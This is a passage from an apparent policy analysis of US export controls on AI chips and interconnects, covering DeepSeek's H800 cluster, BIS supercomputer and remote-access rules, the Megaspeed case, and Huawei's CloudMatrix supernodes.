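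The exchange also used some of the GPUs' computing power. An H800 has 132 groups of processors, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek set aside 20, or 15%, for communication. These 20 moved data between InfiniBand and NVLink and added up the experts' results. DeepSeek's engineers called this use of expensive hardware inefficient and asked chip makers to build separate processors for communication.

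The whole run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster. The main training stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of those hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

### What the slower links cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek published no comparison with H100s, but its figures suggest that it lost little computing time to slower NVLink. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, NVLink could deliver each token to an average of 3.2 experts per node in the time InfiniBand took to bring it there. Each token went to eight experts on four nodes, an average of only two per node, so NVLink had spare capacity and InfiniBand was the bottleneck. The H100's faster NVLink would hardly have sped up delivery.

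The export version of the chip may also have slowed DeepSeek's GPUs by tying up processors for communication. DeepSeek set aside 20 groups of processors for this work, and the GPUs could have run at most about 18% faster if all 20 had been free to calculate. But H100s would also have needed some processors to pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink, so at most part of that loss came from the export version.

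*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the GPUs sustained 432 teraflops each, about 44% of their peak speed at 16 bits. That is slightly more than the 400 teraflops assumed for an H100 in the worked examples. But the comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic at 8 bits, which can run twice as fast.

The number of chips probably limited DeepSeek more than the bandwidth between them did. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but its engineers write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. They don't specify which policies. Eight times as many H800s would have given DeepSeek far more computing power than restoring full NVLink speed to the ones it had.

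Interconnect limits may work better against other companies than this one did against DeepSeek. Many companies lack engineers who can rewrite communication software down to individual GPU instructions, as DeepSeek's did. A company training a dense model with tensor parallelism would also have lost more speed. The export rules may not have pushed DeepSeek towards a mixture-of-experts model. Such models need much less computation for their size, so it might well have built one on H100s too.

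The run was also modest in size, at 3.7 × 10^24 operations (about 250 billion per token), or about a twenty-seventh of the 10^26 benchmark. At the same efficiency, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need about 33,000 H800s. DeepSeek's engineers expected their method to keep hiding communication in larger models as long as the ratio of calculation to communication stayed the same, but this run didn't test that on tens of thousands of GPUs.

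The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued in April 2025 that DeepSeek's cluster probably breached the separate US restriction on chips for supercomputers in China, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. If so, DeepSeek's success is evidence of weak enforcement as well as of a badly chosen bandwidth limit.

The DeepSeek case is even weaker evidence of what a limit on InfiniBand would do, because DeepSeek had as much InfiniBand bandwidth per GPU as its American competitors. Since communication already took as long as calculation, halving that bandwidth could have nearly doubled the time for the layers with experts. A limit on the scale-out network might therefore have hurt DeepSeek much more than the limit on NVLink did. But to work, it would have had to cover equally fast Ethernet too, and DeepSeek could have redesigned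 the model again, for example by limiting each token to two nodes.

### Proposals to limit the network itself

When BIS dropped the bandwidth test, it asked for advice on how to exempt more chips that would not be a concern for training large AI systems. In January 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a "fixed set" approach in the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Each chip would be able to communicate at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A buyer could run models or train small ones on the group, but could not combine thousands of chips into a training cluster.

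A fixed set improves on the 2022 test because it directly limits how many chips a buyer can connect, whichever network the buyer uses. Under the 2022 test, the H800's links were slower, but NVIDIA's customers could still connect any number of H800s.

It is hard to choose the size of the group and the speed of its connections to the outside. Suppose DeepSeek had been restricted to groups of 64 GPUs, with one group for the experts of each layer. All the expert traffic would stay inside a group, and the pipeline traffic between groups would average only about 6 Gb/s per GPU. Exchanging gradients would add some traffic, but ordinary 10 Gb/s Ethernet might still be enough. The outside connections would have to be considerably slower than 10 Gb/s to prevent a large training run. Training methods that synchronise less often would require an even lower limit.

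Smaller groups would be more restrictive, but they would also hinder permitted uses. DeepSeek's standard set-up for generating V3's answers used 320 GPUs, with the experts spread across all of them. A group that size could also perform about 10^24 operations in 90 days at 400 teraflops per GPU, more than a quarter of the operations used to train V3. Regulators would have to either accept some sizeable training runs or make the chips much less useful for running large models.

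NVIDIA opposes building controls into its chips. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches would give hackers a way into the chips. Chips restricted to a fixed set would keep working within their group, so the restriction is not a kill switch. But the manufacturer would need secure ways to identify each chip and replace any that failed, and attackers could look for weaknesses in both processes.

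Some researchers doubt that limits on hardware can keep up with improvements in software. *Whack-a-Chip*, a critique of US chip controls, argues that Tencent's use of H20s to run a leading model shows that efficient software can make up for weaker chips. DeepSeek's four-node limit is a similar example from training. The argument is strongest against modest limits like the one on NVLink, because software can't easily make up for a network that is a hundred times slower.

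Another option is to require licences for fast switches or for the optical transceivers that connect them. This would leave the chips unchanged and could cover both InfiniBand and Ethernet. But ordinary data centres use the same equipment, so a limit based on speed alone would affect many buyers who don't train AI models. Companies raised a similar problem in their comments on the 2022 rule. One asked BIS to exempt networking equipment for the office network of a supercomputer manufacturer. BIS agreed that the rule did not cover such equipment if it played no part in developing, producing or operating a supercomputer, but left exporters to check how the buyer would use it.

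Other companies warned that broad controls give Chinese suppliers more business and encourage foreign manufacturers to remove American parts from their products. BIS replied that it had aimed the 2022 controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but China did not make. Optical transceivers fit that description poorly, because Chinese companies are among the world's largest manufacturers of them.

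## Controls on buyers and uses, and what still reaches China

A network switch that needs no licence for China under its ECCN may still need one because of the buyer or the intended use. If the buyer is on the Entity List, even a copper cable can need a licence. The US supercomputer rule covers less network equipment, applying to GPU servers in a large Chinese cluster but possibly not to the switches between them. US policy on the GPUs themselves changed twice in 2026. In January, BIS began to consider licences for NVIDIA's H200 in China, and in November it restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies in other countries.

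### What counts as a supercomputer

The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on supercomputers in October 2022, in the same rule as its first AI-chip limits. The EAR define a supercomputer as a computing system with a maximum theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. With racks 6.5 feet high, that volume covers 6,400 square feet of floor. If each rack and its share of the aisles take up 16 square feet, the space holds 400 racks, or 12,800 GPUs at 32 per rack. A training cluster will usually reach the speed threshold long before it fills the space.

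The number of GPUs this takes depends on which 32-bit speed counts. NVIDIA publishes one figure for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and a higher one for TF32, a format for its chips' matrix units. Software stores TF32 numbers in 32 bits, but the chip multiplies using only 19 of those bits.

| Chip | Ordinary 32-bit speed | Chips for 200 petaflops | TF32 speed | Chips for 200 petaflops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
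| H800 | 67 teraflops | about 2,990 | 495 teraflops | about 400 |
| H20 | 44 teraflops | about 4,550 | 74 teraflops | about 2,700 |
| H200 | 67 teraflops | about 2,990 | 495 teraflops | about 400 |

At 64-bit precision, the H800 and H20 each reach only about 1 teraflop, so it would take 100,000 of them to meet the definition. The H200 is much faster, so about 1,500 would be enough if its matrix units count.

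The definition refers to "single-precision" arithmetic, which usually means the full 32-bit format, so ordinary 32-bit speeds seem closer to its wording than TF32 speeds. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s was a supercomputer under the definition only if TF32 speeds count. Its theoretical speed was 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below the limit, but about 1,010 petaflops in TF32, five times the limit.

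Any cluster big enough for a very large training run meets the definition on either count. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, more than ten times the number needed to meet the definition, since the H100 has the same 32-bit speed as the H200. A run of 10^25 operations in the same time takes about 3,200, slightly more than the minimum.

The calculation does not include network speed, so a builder gains nothing under this rule by choosing Ethernet over InfiniBand. Whether a fabric connects the servers might matter, though, because the definition applies to a "system". A hall of servers that each answer users' questions separately is arguably many small systems, but that is much harder to argue if one fabric joins them all.

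### Does the supercomputer rule cover the network?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence when an exporter knows that a listed item is for a supercomputer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers installation, operation, maintenance and repair as well as construction, so it can block spare parts for an existing cluster. Licence exceptions do not apply.

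However, the rule lists only integrated circuits, computers, electronic assemblies and components, and only under particular ECCNs. Entry 4A003 is on the list, but 5A991, the lower tier for telecommunications equipment, is not. The likely results for a Chinese supercomputer are:

| Item | Entry | Does the supercomputer rule apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfiniBand switch, if it aggregates computers' performance | 4A003.g | Probably |
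| Any other InfiniBand or Ethernet switch | 5A991 | No |
| Adapter with encryption | 5A002 or 5A992 | Probably |
| Adapter without encryption | 5A991 | No |
| Passive copper cable | EAR99 | No |
| GPU server with adapters inside | 4A003.z or 5A992.z | Yes |

Whether the supercomputer rule covers an InfiniBand switch therefore depends on the same disputed classification. In 2023, BIS wrote that it would not classify a router or switch in the computer category. If that includes InfiniBand switches, they belong in 5A991 and the rule does not cover them, even though they connect the parts of a supercomputer. If they belong in 4A003.g, the rule probably applies. The wording leaves some doubt because 4A003.g describes "equipment", which is not one of the four kinds of item in the rule, but a switch could plausibly count as a component.

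Encryption can decide whether the supercomputer rule applies to an adapter, even though it makes no difference to how well the adapter carries training traffic. Licence exception ENC would cover many sales of encrypting adapters to commercial buyers in China, but not if the exporter knows that they are for a supercomputer.

Switch chips sold separately may also come under the rule. The rule lists entry 3A991, which includes chips that exchange at least 150 GB/s with other chips. The chip in a Quantum-2 switch moves more than 40 times as much. A supplier might then need a licence to sell such chips to a Chinese company that wanted to build its own supercomputer switches, even if NVIDIA could sell that company the finished switch without one. BIS has said it did not mean its 2022 limits to cover telecommunications equipment, so it might not read the entry this way.

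BIS has a special version of the foreign direct product rule for supercomputers in China, which can bring goods made abroad with US technology under the EAR. A switch designed in Israel and made in Taiwan can therefore still be covered, but only if it falls under one of the listed ECCNs.

BIS normally presumes it will refuse a licence for a Chinese supercomputer, but it reviews applications case by case if a foreign-made product outside US control does the same job. An InfiniBand seller could point to foreign Ethernet switches, since Meta got equivalent performance from its InfiniBand and Ethernet networks. NVIDIA made a similar argument in 2019, when it told the European Commission that InfiniBand and Ethernet were substitutes.

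### The dispute over H20 clusters

The biggest public argument about the supercomputer rule was about GPUs. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that NVIDIA's planned sales of H20s to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would probably break the rule. The orders were for about 1.3 million chips, worth more than $16 billion. IFP calculated that the buyers would have to build around 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700 H20s, to stay outside the rule's definition of a supercomputer. It thought this unlikely because AI data centres benefit so much from being large.

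IFP's limit of 2,700 chips matches the H20's TF32 speed. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 4,550 chips and the buyers would need about 290 data centres, which is still implausible. The choice of speed therefore doesn't undermine this part of the argument. A better objection is that the H20 is mainly a chip for running models, so many of the servers might have worked separately. A large building full of them was therefore not necessarily one system.

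IFP's second piece of evidence was Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, which it thought Tencent may have trained on H20s. It estimated that training would have taken at least four months on a cluster below the limit, and concluded that Tencent probably used a larger one. With 4,550 chips instead of 2,700, the estimate falls to about two and a half months, which is an ordinary length for a training run. The evidence that Tencent used H20s is also indirect. IFP's claim about DeepSeek's V3 cluster is weaker still, because the system would exceed the limit only if TF32 counts or if it had more GPUs than the 2,048 H800s.

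The US government acted on the H20 at about the same time. IFP added a note to its article saying that officials had told NVIDIA that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule. NVIDIA itself said only that the government required a licence because of the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. The rule lets BIS require a particular company to get a licence where there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a supercomputer, so BIS did not have to show that Tencent or anyone else had already built one.

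By August 2025 the government had begun granting licences for the H20 after all. IFP had probably found a gap between the rule and how BIS enforced it, but the government's response did not settle how to count 32-bit speed or whether Tencent had broken the law.

BIS could use the same power for networks, for instance by informing NVIDIA that a Chinese company's order for thousands of switches needed a licence because of the supercomputer risk. The power covers "any item subject to the EAR", so a classification under 5A991 might not prevent this. No public notice of this kind about InfiniBand is known.

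### Listed buyers and military uses

For many organisations on the Entity List, BIS requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR, including 5A991 switches and EAR99 cables, so most of these arguments about classification don't apply to them. BIS added the network and chip company Huawei to the list in 2019, the server maker Inspur in 2023 and the AI developer Zhipu in January 2025. NVIDIA therefore has to check who is buying an InfiniBand switch before relying on the switch's ECCN.

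Supercomputer operators and suppliers have been on the Entity List for years. In October 2022, BIS also began requiring licences for more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, many of them connected with supercomputing. It therefore matters much less for those buyers whether equipment comes from the United States.

The list covers any kind of equipment but only the organisations that BIS has named, which is the opposite weakness to the supercomputer rule's. A new AI company with a 20,000-GPU cluster isn't covered until BIS adds it. BIS can list an organisation for its activities even if it has broken no US rule, so the list can expand quickly, but BIS adds names only after some event has drawn its attention.

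Part 744 of the EAR, which CustomsMobile reprints, also has sections on military and military-intelligence uses. The military rule applies to a set list of goods when they go to China, so an exporter has to check whether a particular switch is on it. The military-intelligence rule covers everything subject to the EAR, so an American company could not knowingly supply even a copper cable for a Chinese intelligence agency's cluster without a licence.

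The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the military-intelligence rule to AI in its policy statement of May 2025. The statement covers three activities: supplying hardware to a company that will train models for Chinese parties, letting such a company use hardware already abroad, and, for Americans, helping with the training. Under the statement, these require a licence only if the exporter or helper knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, so training a model for a Chinese company is not enough by itself. Exporters may not deliberately avoid finding out how the model will be used. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such work even if they had not violated the EAR.

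This is potentially the broadest control on networks, because it is not limited to chips or particular ECCNs. It is also hard to apply, because a company selling switches has little way of knowing who will use the models its buyer trains or runs. The same general-purpose language model can summarise business documents for one customer and intercepted messages for another.

On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which advises exporters to check who owns a customer, when it was founded and whether its data centre has the power, cooling and space for the servers it is ordering. The guidance does not mention the network. It recommends extra scrutiny for data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Ten megawatts is enough for about 7,000 H100s if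 each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server.

### How the rules differ for Russia and Iran

Russia and Iran are also under US arms embargoes, so the supercomputer rule applies to them as it does to China. The rule matters less for Russia and Iran because they face much broader restrictions.

Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send Russia anything on the Commerce Control List, including 5A991 items, and many EAR99 goods. BIS refuses nearly all of these applications. NVIDIA can probably ship an InfiniBand adapter that lacks encryption to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence, but it needs one to ship the same adapter to any Russian buyer.

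In addition to the EAR, the Treasury Department enforces a near-total trade embargo on Iran. It covers almost all goods from the United States or American companies, so a plain copper cable needs authorisation just as a GPU does.

The classification of an InfiniBand switch therefore matters a lot for exports to China but little for exports to Russia or Iran. A ban on exports to a whole country is easier to apply, because customs officers and exporters don't have to judge what the switch was designed for or how the buyer will use it. But China buys far more American technology than Russia or Iran, so banning exports to China would cost US companies far more.

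### The H200 policy

A fabric is of little use without GPUs to connect, and US export policy on GPUs has recently become more permissive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously presumed that it would refuse licences for chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), in force since 15 January 2026, introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200's TPP of about 15,800 is under the limit, while the B200's, at about 36,000, is well over it.

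The applicant must show that sales to China won't delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

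The volume cap still allows very large clusters. If NVIDIA shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could in principle send 500,000 to China, enough for 15 clusters of 32,000 chips each.

The policy also departs from the US government's 2022 approach to bandwidth by setting no maximum. Applicants must report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, and the laboratory must confirm it. The H200 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, 50% more than the 600 GB/s limit that led NVIDIA to design the H800.

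It is not entirely clear how the policy fits with the supercomputer rule. About 3,000 H200s count as a supercomputer whichever speed figure BIS uses, and the applicant must certify that no end-use control prohibits the sale. But BIS states that the new case-by-case policy applies when an application meets the criteria of several review policies, so it can approve a large H200 cluster in China. That provision covers only the GPUs. If a buyer orders InfiniBand switches separately and they fall under 4A003.g, BIS would still apply a presumption of denial unless the seller could show that foreign switches would do the same job. BIS would probably consider the GPUs and the network together, because it would make little sense to license one and then refuse the other.

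China has limited these sales as well. Its regulators summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. In January 2026, as the US government was moving to allow H200 sales, Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents that the chip was not allowed in. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips, and it can use access to its market as leverage in trade talks. A US licence therefore doesn't guarantee that chips will arrive, and a fall in NVIDIA's Chinese sales isn't good evidence that US controls are working.

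The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes refusal for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, because the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS issued guidance on overseas subsidiaries in May 2026, and in its November rule it describes this requirement as already in force. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Malaysia. That seems backwards if the aim is to keep the chips out of China, but it means every legal shipment passes through an American laboratory.

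### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also train a model on chips it does not own, and for years US export controls largely did not cover this. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley Rein, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A data centre in Singapore could therefore rent GPUs to a Chinese company that could not have imported them, as long as the data centre had obtained them legally and did not know of a prohibited military use.

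The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 changed this by requiring a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

At 400 teraflops each, 760 H100s can perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is nearly two thirds of what DeepSeek used to train V3, but only a quarter of a 10^25-operation run and about a fortieth of a 10^26-operation run. The threshold is low enough to cover any rented cluster that could train a leading model quickly. It is also much lower than the 10-megawatt level in the 2025 guidance, although that level applied to a data centre's whole capacity and only triggered extra checks.

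The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026. Data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". Press and legal summaries have differed on whether the rule took effect at once or after 90 days, but BIS's text has both dates because they apply to different companies. Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster.

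The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it receives the chips. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of refusal for chips that a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary wants to own. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. Training a recommender can use the same GPUs as training a language model, so BIS will need a way to tell what the customers are doing.

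BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster say it contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. If Wiley Rein are right about the earlier law, a company that only rented out its chips before November 2026 generally broke no export rule, however large the cluster.

BIS considers networks only when deciding what to count towards the rule's 12,000,000 threshold. It counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work over a network as "a unified whole". An exporter does not need a licence under this rule to send a switch classified under 4A003.g or 5A991 to the same data centre.

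### Evidence of InfiniBand in China

Neither the 2025 guidance nor the 2026 rules mention InfiniBand or limit the speed of a scale-out network. Chinese companies have used InfiniBand. Mellanox supplied most of China's dedicated network equipment before NVIDIA bought the company, and DeepSeek's V3 cluster connected 2,048 GPUs with InfiniBand. A network of that size would take about 96 switches with 64 ports each.

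DeepSeek's purchase was probably legal. IFP notes that NVIDIA sold H800s freely in China for nearly seven months before the United States restricted them, and there is no public evidence that anyone smuggled the adapters or switches. DeepSeek has not said when it bought the network equipment or from whom. NVIDIA may have sold the equipment without a licence because it classified it under 5A991, or it may have obtained licences for the switches. Because either is possible, DeepSeek's use of InfiniBand doesn't show how US law classifies the equipment.

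There is much less evidence about current sales. NVIDIA's Chinese-language website promotes its Quantum InfiniBand switches, which suggests that the company still wants Chinese customers for them. But the website doesn't show that NVIDIA has shipped a particular switch to China, or that it could do so without a licence. NVIDIA reports its total revenue from China but not its InfiniBand revenue there.

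Licence records would be more useful. If BIS published how many applications it received for 4A003.g switches bound for China, and how many it refused, outsiders could tell whether sellers treat InfiniBand as controlled. Without those figures, the safest conclusion is that large amounts of InfiniBand equipment reached China lawfully until at least 2023, and that nobody outside NVIDIA and the US government knows how much still does.

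Networking equipment already in China will remain useful for years. A 400 Gb/s fabric bought for H800s can also connect H20s, H200s or, with suitable adapters and software, Chinese chips. A new export rule would mostly affect expansion and replacement parts.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a data-centre company headquartered in Singapore, has become the best-known example of concerns about Chinese access to American chips in Southeast Asia. Its assets rose about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press (2026). Its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024. Megaspeed's website advertises a partnership with NVIDIA.

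In 2025, Megaspeed faced allegations of illegally shipping advanced NVIDIA chips to China. The company said that December that there was "no evidence" of such exports. Singapore has said it is investigating. A headline that appears alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleges that Jensen Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive enabled more than $7 billion of NVIDIA chip sales to China. The headline alone is weak evidence for such a large figure, and it does not distinguish between chips that entered China and chips elsewhere that served Chinese customers.

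The case became a political scandal in late October 2026. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had found a close relationship between Huang and the former Megaspeed executive, and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the newspaper's reports of an affair. China denied trying to entrap Huang, and President Trump announced that the FBI was investigating. NVIDIA began an internal investigation but said it had "no reason to believe" that the relationship had compromised national security or company secrets.

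Revell, Kazin and Betz (2026) report in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* that Huang resigned on 12 November, during that investigation. His resignation shows how seriously NVIDIA's board took the matter, but it is not evidence that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The claims about espionage and exports are also separate, and either could be true without the other.

In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but the Commerce Department had for some time been expected to restrict remote access. The rule would apply to Megaspeed if the company rents enough computing power to Chinese companies. Singapore is also one of the five countries where advanced chips now generally need a licence.

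Public accounts of the case concern GPUs and do not identify the networks that connect them. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in its data centres, Chinese customers could have used a complete cluster, including its network, without importing any switches. If someone moved servers to China, the adapters went with them, but the buyer would still have needed switches.

Megaspeed says it has cooperated with BIS, and it has hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its export controls. A reliable count could show whether any chips are missing, but investigators would need the data centres' customer and usage records to find out who used the rest.

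## Building large clusters without InfiniBand

A builder who can't get InfiniBand can use another network or a training method that needs less communication. Chinese companies have made most of their progress with other networks. ByteDance has trained on more than 10,000 GPUs over Ethernet, Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems that each connect 384 of its own chips, and the server maker Sugon has developed its own version of InfiniBand. But there is little public evidence that the largest all-Chinese systems have trained leading models, and Chinese AI chips still depend on foreign technology. Training over slow links also works, but documented runs have used hundreds of times less computation than the 10^26-operation benchmark.

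### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips through UnifiedBus, the company's counterpart to NVLink. Huawei calls it a supernode, meaning a large group of nodes that share one scale-up network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Huawei employees, describes the design.

Each of the supernode's 48 nodes has eight Ascend chips, four CPUs and seven UnifiedBus switch chips. The nodes fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold a second layer of 112 switch chips. Each second-layer chip has 48 ports, one for every node, which is why the supernode has 48 nodes and 384 Ascend chips. It uses 448 switch chips in all, more than one per Ascend chip.

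*StrataCL* (Hu, Qin et al., 2026) reports that UnifiedBus gives each Ascend chip nearly 400 GB/s. That is close to the 450 GB/s each way that NVLink gives an H100, but NVLink connects only eight H100s at that speed. A 400 Gb/s InfiniBand link carries 50 GB/s.

Zuo's team reports that communication between nodes loses less than 3% of bandwidth and adds under 1 microsecond of latency. Hu's team, which also includes Huawei engineers, measured a larger difference. Two chips in the same node exchanged data at 170 GB/s with a latency of 0.7 microseconds, compared with 150 GB/s and 2.1 microseconds for chips in different nodes. The connection between nodes is still three times as fast as 400 Gb/s InfiniBand.

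Zuo and colleagues also compared the exchange between experts in a mixture-of-experts model with DeepSeek's published results for H800s, which used RDMA between nodes. These are the figures for 256 processors:

| Exchange | H800 | CloudMatrix 384 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending tokens to experts | 194 microseconds, 39 GB/s | 152 microseconds, 54 GB/s |
| Returning the results | 360 microseconds, 40 GB/s | 149 microseconds, 103 GB/s |

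An Ascend 910C contains two processors, so the bandwidth per chip is twice the figure shown. The system scaled less well when sending tokens. Bandwidth per processor fell from 71 GB/s with eight processors to 54 GB/s with 256. The engineers call this a bottleneck they still have to fix.

They also ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 256 Ascend chips. When generating text, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second, or 1.29 per teraflop of its peak speed. The published figures they cite for NVIDIA's H800 and H100 range from 0.93 to 1.17. Huawei's network and software therefore seem to keep its chips at least as busy as NVIDIA's do, although some NVIDIA systems produced more tokens per chip. The test didn't cover training, which puts different demands on a network.

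Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.2, which also has 671 billion parameters, on 256 chips to measure the time per step. With Huawei's standard communication software, exchanging data during calculations slowed those calculations by 25%, partly because a processor needs half of its 48 vector cores, which handle simpler arithmetic and move data, to get close to full UnifiedBus speed. The team's new software made training steps up to 1.4 times as fast. This test shows that the system can train a very large model, but not that it can do so for months on thousands of chips.

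### How a larger scale-up network reduces the load on the rest

UnifiedBus runs only within a supernode. A cluster of several CloudMatrix 384s still needs a scale-out RoCE network to connect them, but that network carries much less traffic.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, eight GPUs share each copy of the model and each GPU sends about 35 GB of gradients per step over the scale-out network. In a 384-chip supernode, the chips can first add up their gradients over UnifiedBus. Each chip then exchanges only its share of the total with its counterparts in other supernodes:

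2 × 140 GB / 384 ≈ 0.73 GB

The 0.73 GB is one forty-eighth of 35 GB, because the supernode has 48 times as many chips as an eight-GPU node. A 25 Gb/s link could carry it in about 0.23 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds in the original example. Each chip also has to send about 34 GB over UnifiedBus, which takes about another 0.2 seconds at 150 GB/s.

Zuo and colleagues at Huawei draw a similar conclusion. They expect tensor and expert parallelism to stay mostly inside a supernode, and suggest that an ordinary data-centre network could carry the remaining traffic for most AI work. If they are right, a country that can build large scale-up networks needs InfiniBand much less, though this doesn't help a company that has only eight-GPU servers.

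### The cost in power and optics

CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives its peak speed as 300 petaflops at 16 bits, almost double that of NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 rack, and its power consumption as 4.1 times the rack's. It therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing speed. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives its total power consumption as around 560 kilowatts.

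At 40% of peak speed, a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations would take about 41,000 Ascend chips, or 107 supernodes, drawing 60 megawatts. NVIDIA's racks would need about 25 megawatts at the same percentage of peak speed. Over 90 days, the difference is about 76 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $6 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small part of the cost of such a cluster. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of power but is short of chips.

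The network uses some of the extra power. NVIDIA connects the GPUs in its rack with copper, but Huawei's system spreads over 16 racks and relies on optics. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical modules at 400 Gb/s, or 18 per Ascend chip. NVIDIA announced a 256-GPU system with a similar design in 2022 but never put it into production, because its optical modules made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei seems to have accepted these drawbacks because it had no better chip to offer.

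### Huawei's newer systems

TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, with 15,488, along with clusters of more than 500,000 and 1 million chips. The 500,000-chip design joins 64 SuperPoDs and supports both RoCE and a version of UnifiedBus that runs over Ethernet, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*.

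The hardware shown so far is smaller. Huawei first exhibited a working Atlas 950 in July 2026, with 1,024 chips in cabinets of 64 each (李, *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*, 2026). By September, Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use, according to TechNode (*Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). Huawei planned to offer them as a cloud service in China from 30 September and elsewhere from 30 November (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026).

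ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes a cluster that opened in southern China in November. It is the first to use the Ascend 950DT, the version of the chip that Huawei chose for the SuperPoD. The cluster cost about $150 million and is meant for foreign customers. According to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek is planning a much larger, gigawatt-scale cluster.

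Huawei's next supernode will use 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, about a quarter of the number it announced for the Atlas 960 SuperPoD. The system places the optics close to the chips instead of in plug-in modules. Huawei says 5,500 of these optical units replace 40,000 800 Gb/s modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 14 watts per module replaced. The first version of the chip is due in early 2027, so the system's performance is still a projection.

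Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the older Ascend 910C by September 2026. If each has 384 chips, their combined peak speed equals that of about 300,000 H100s, or 1.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power. That would be enough for nine simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations, but the supernodes are spread across internet companies, telecom operators, banks, hospitals and other customers. Each run would need 107 supernodes, and no public evidence shows that many working on a single training run.

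### Sugon's version of InfiniBand

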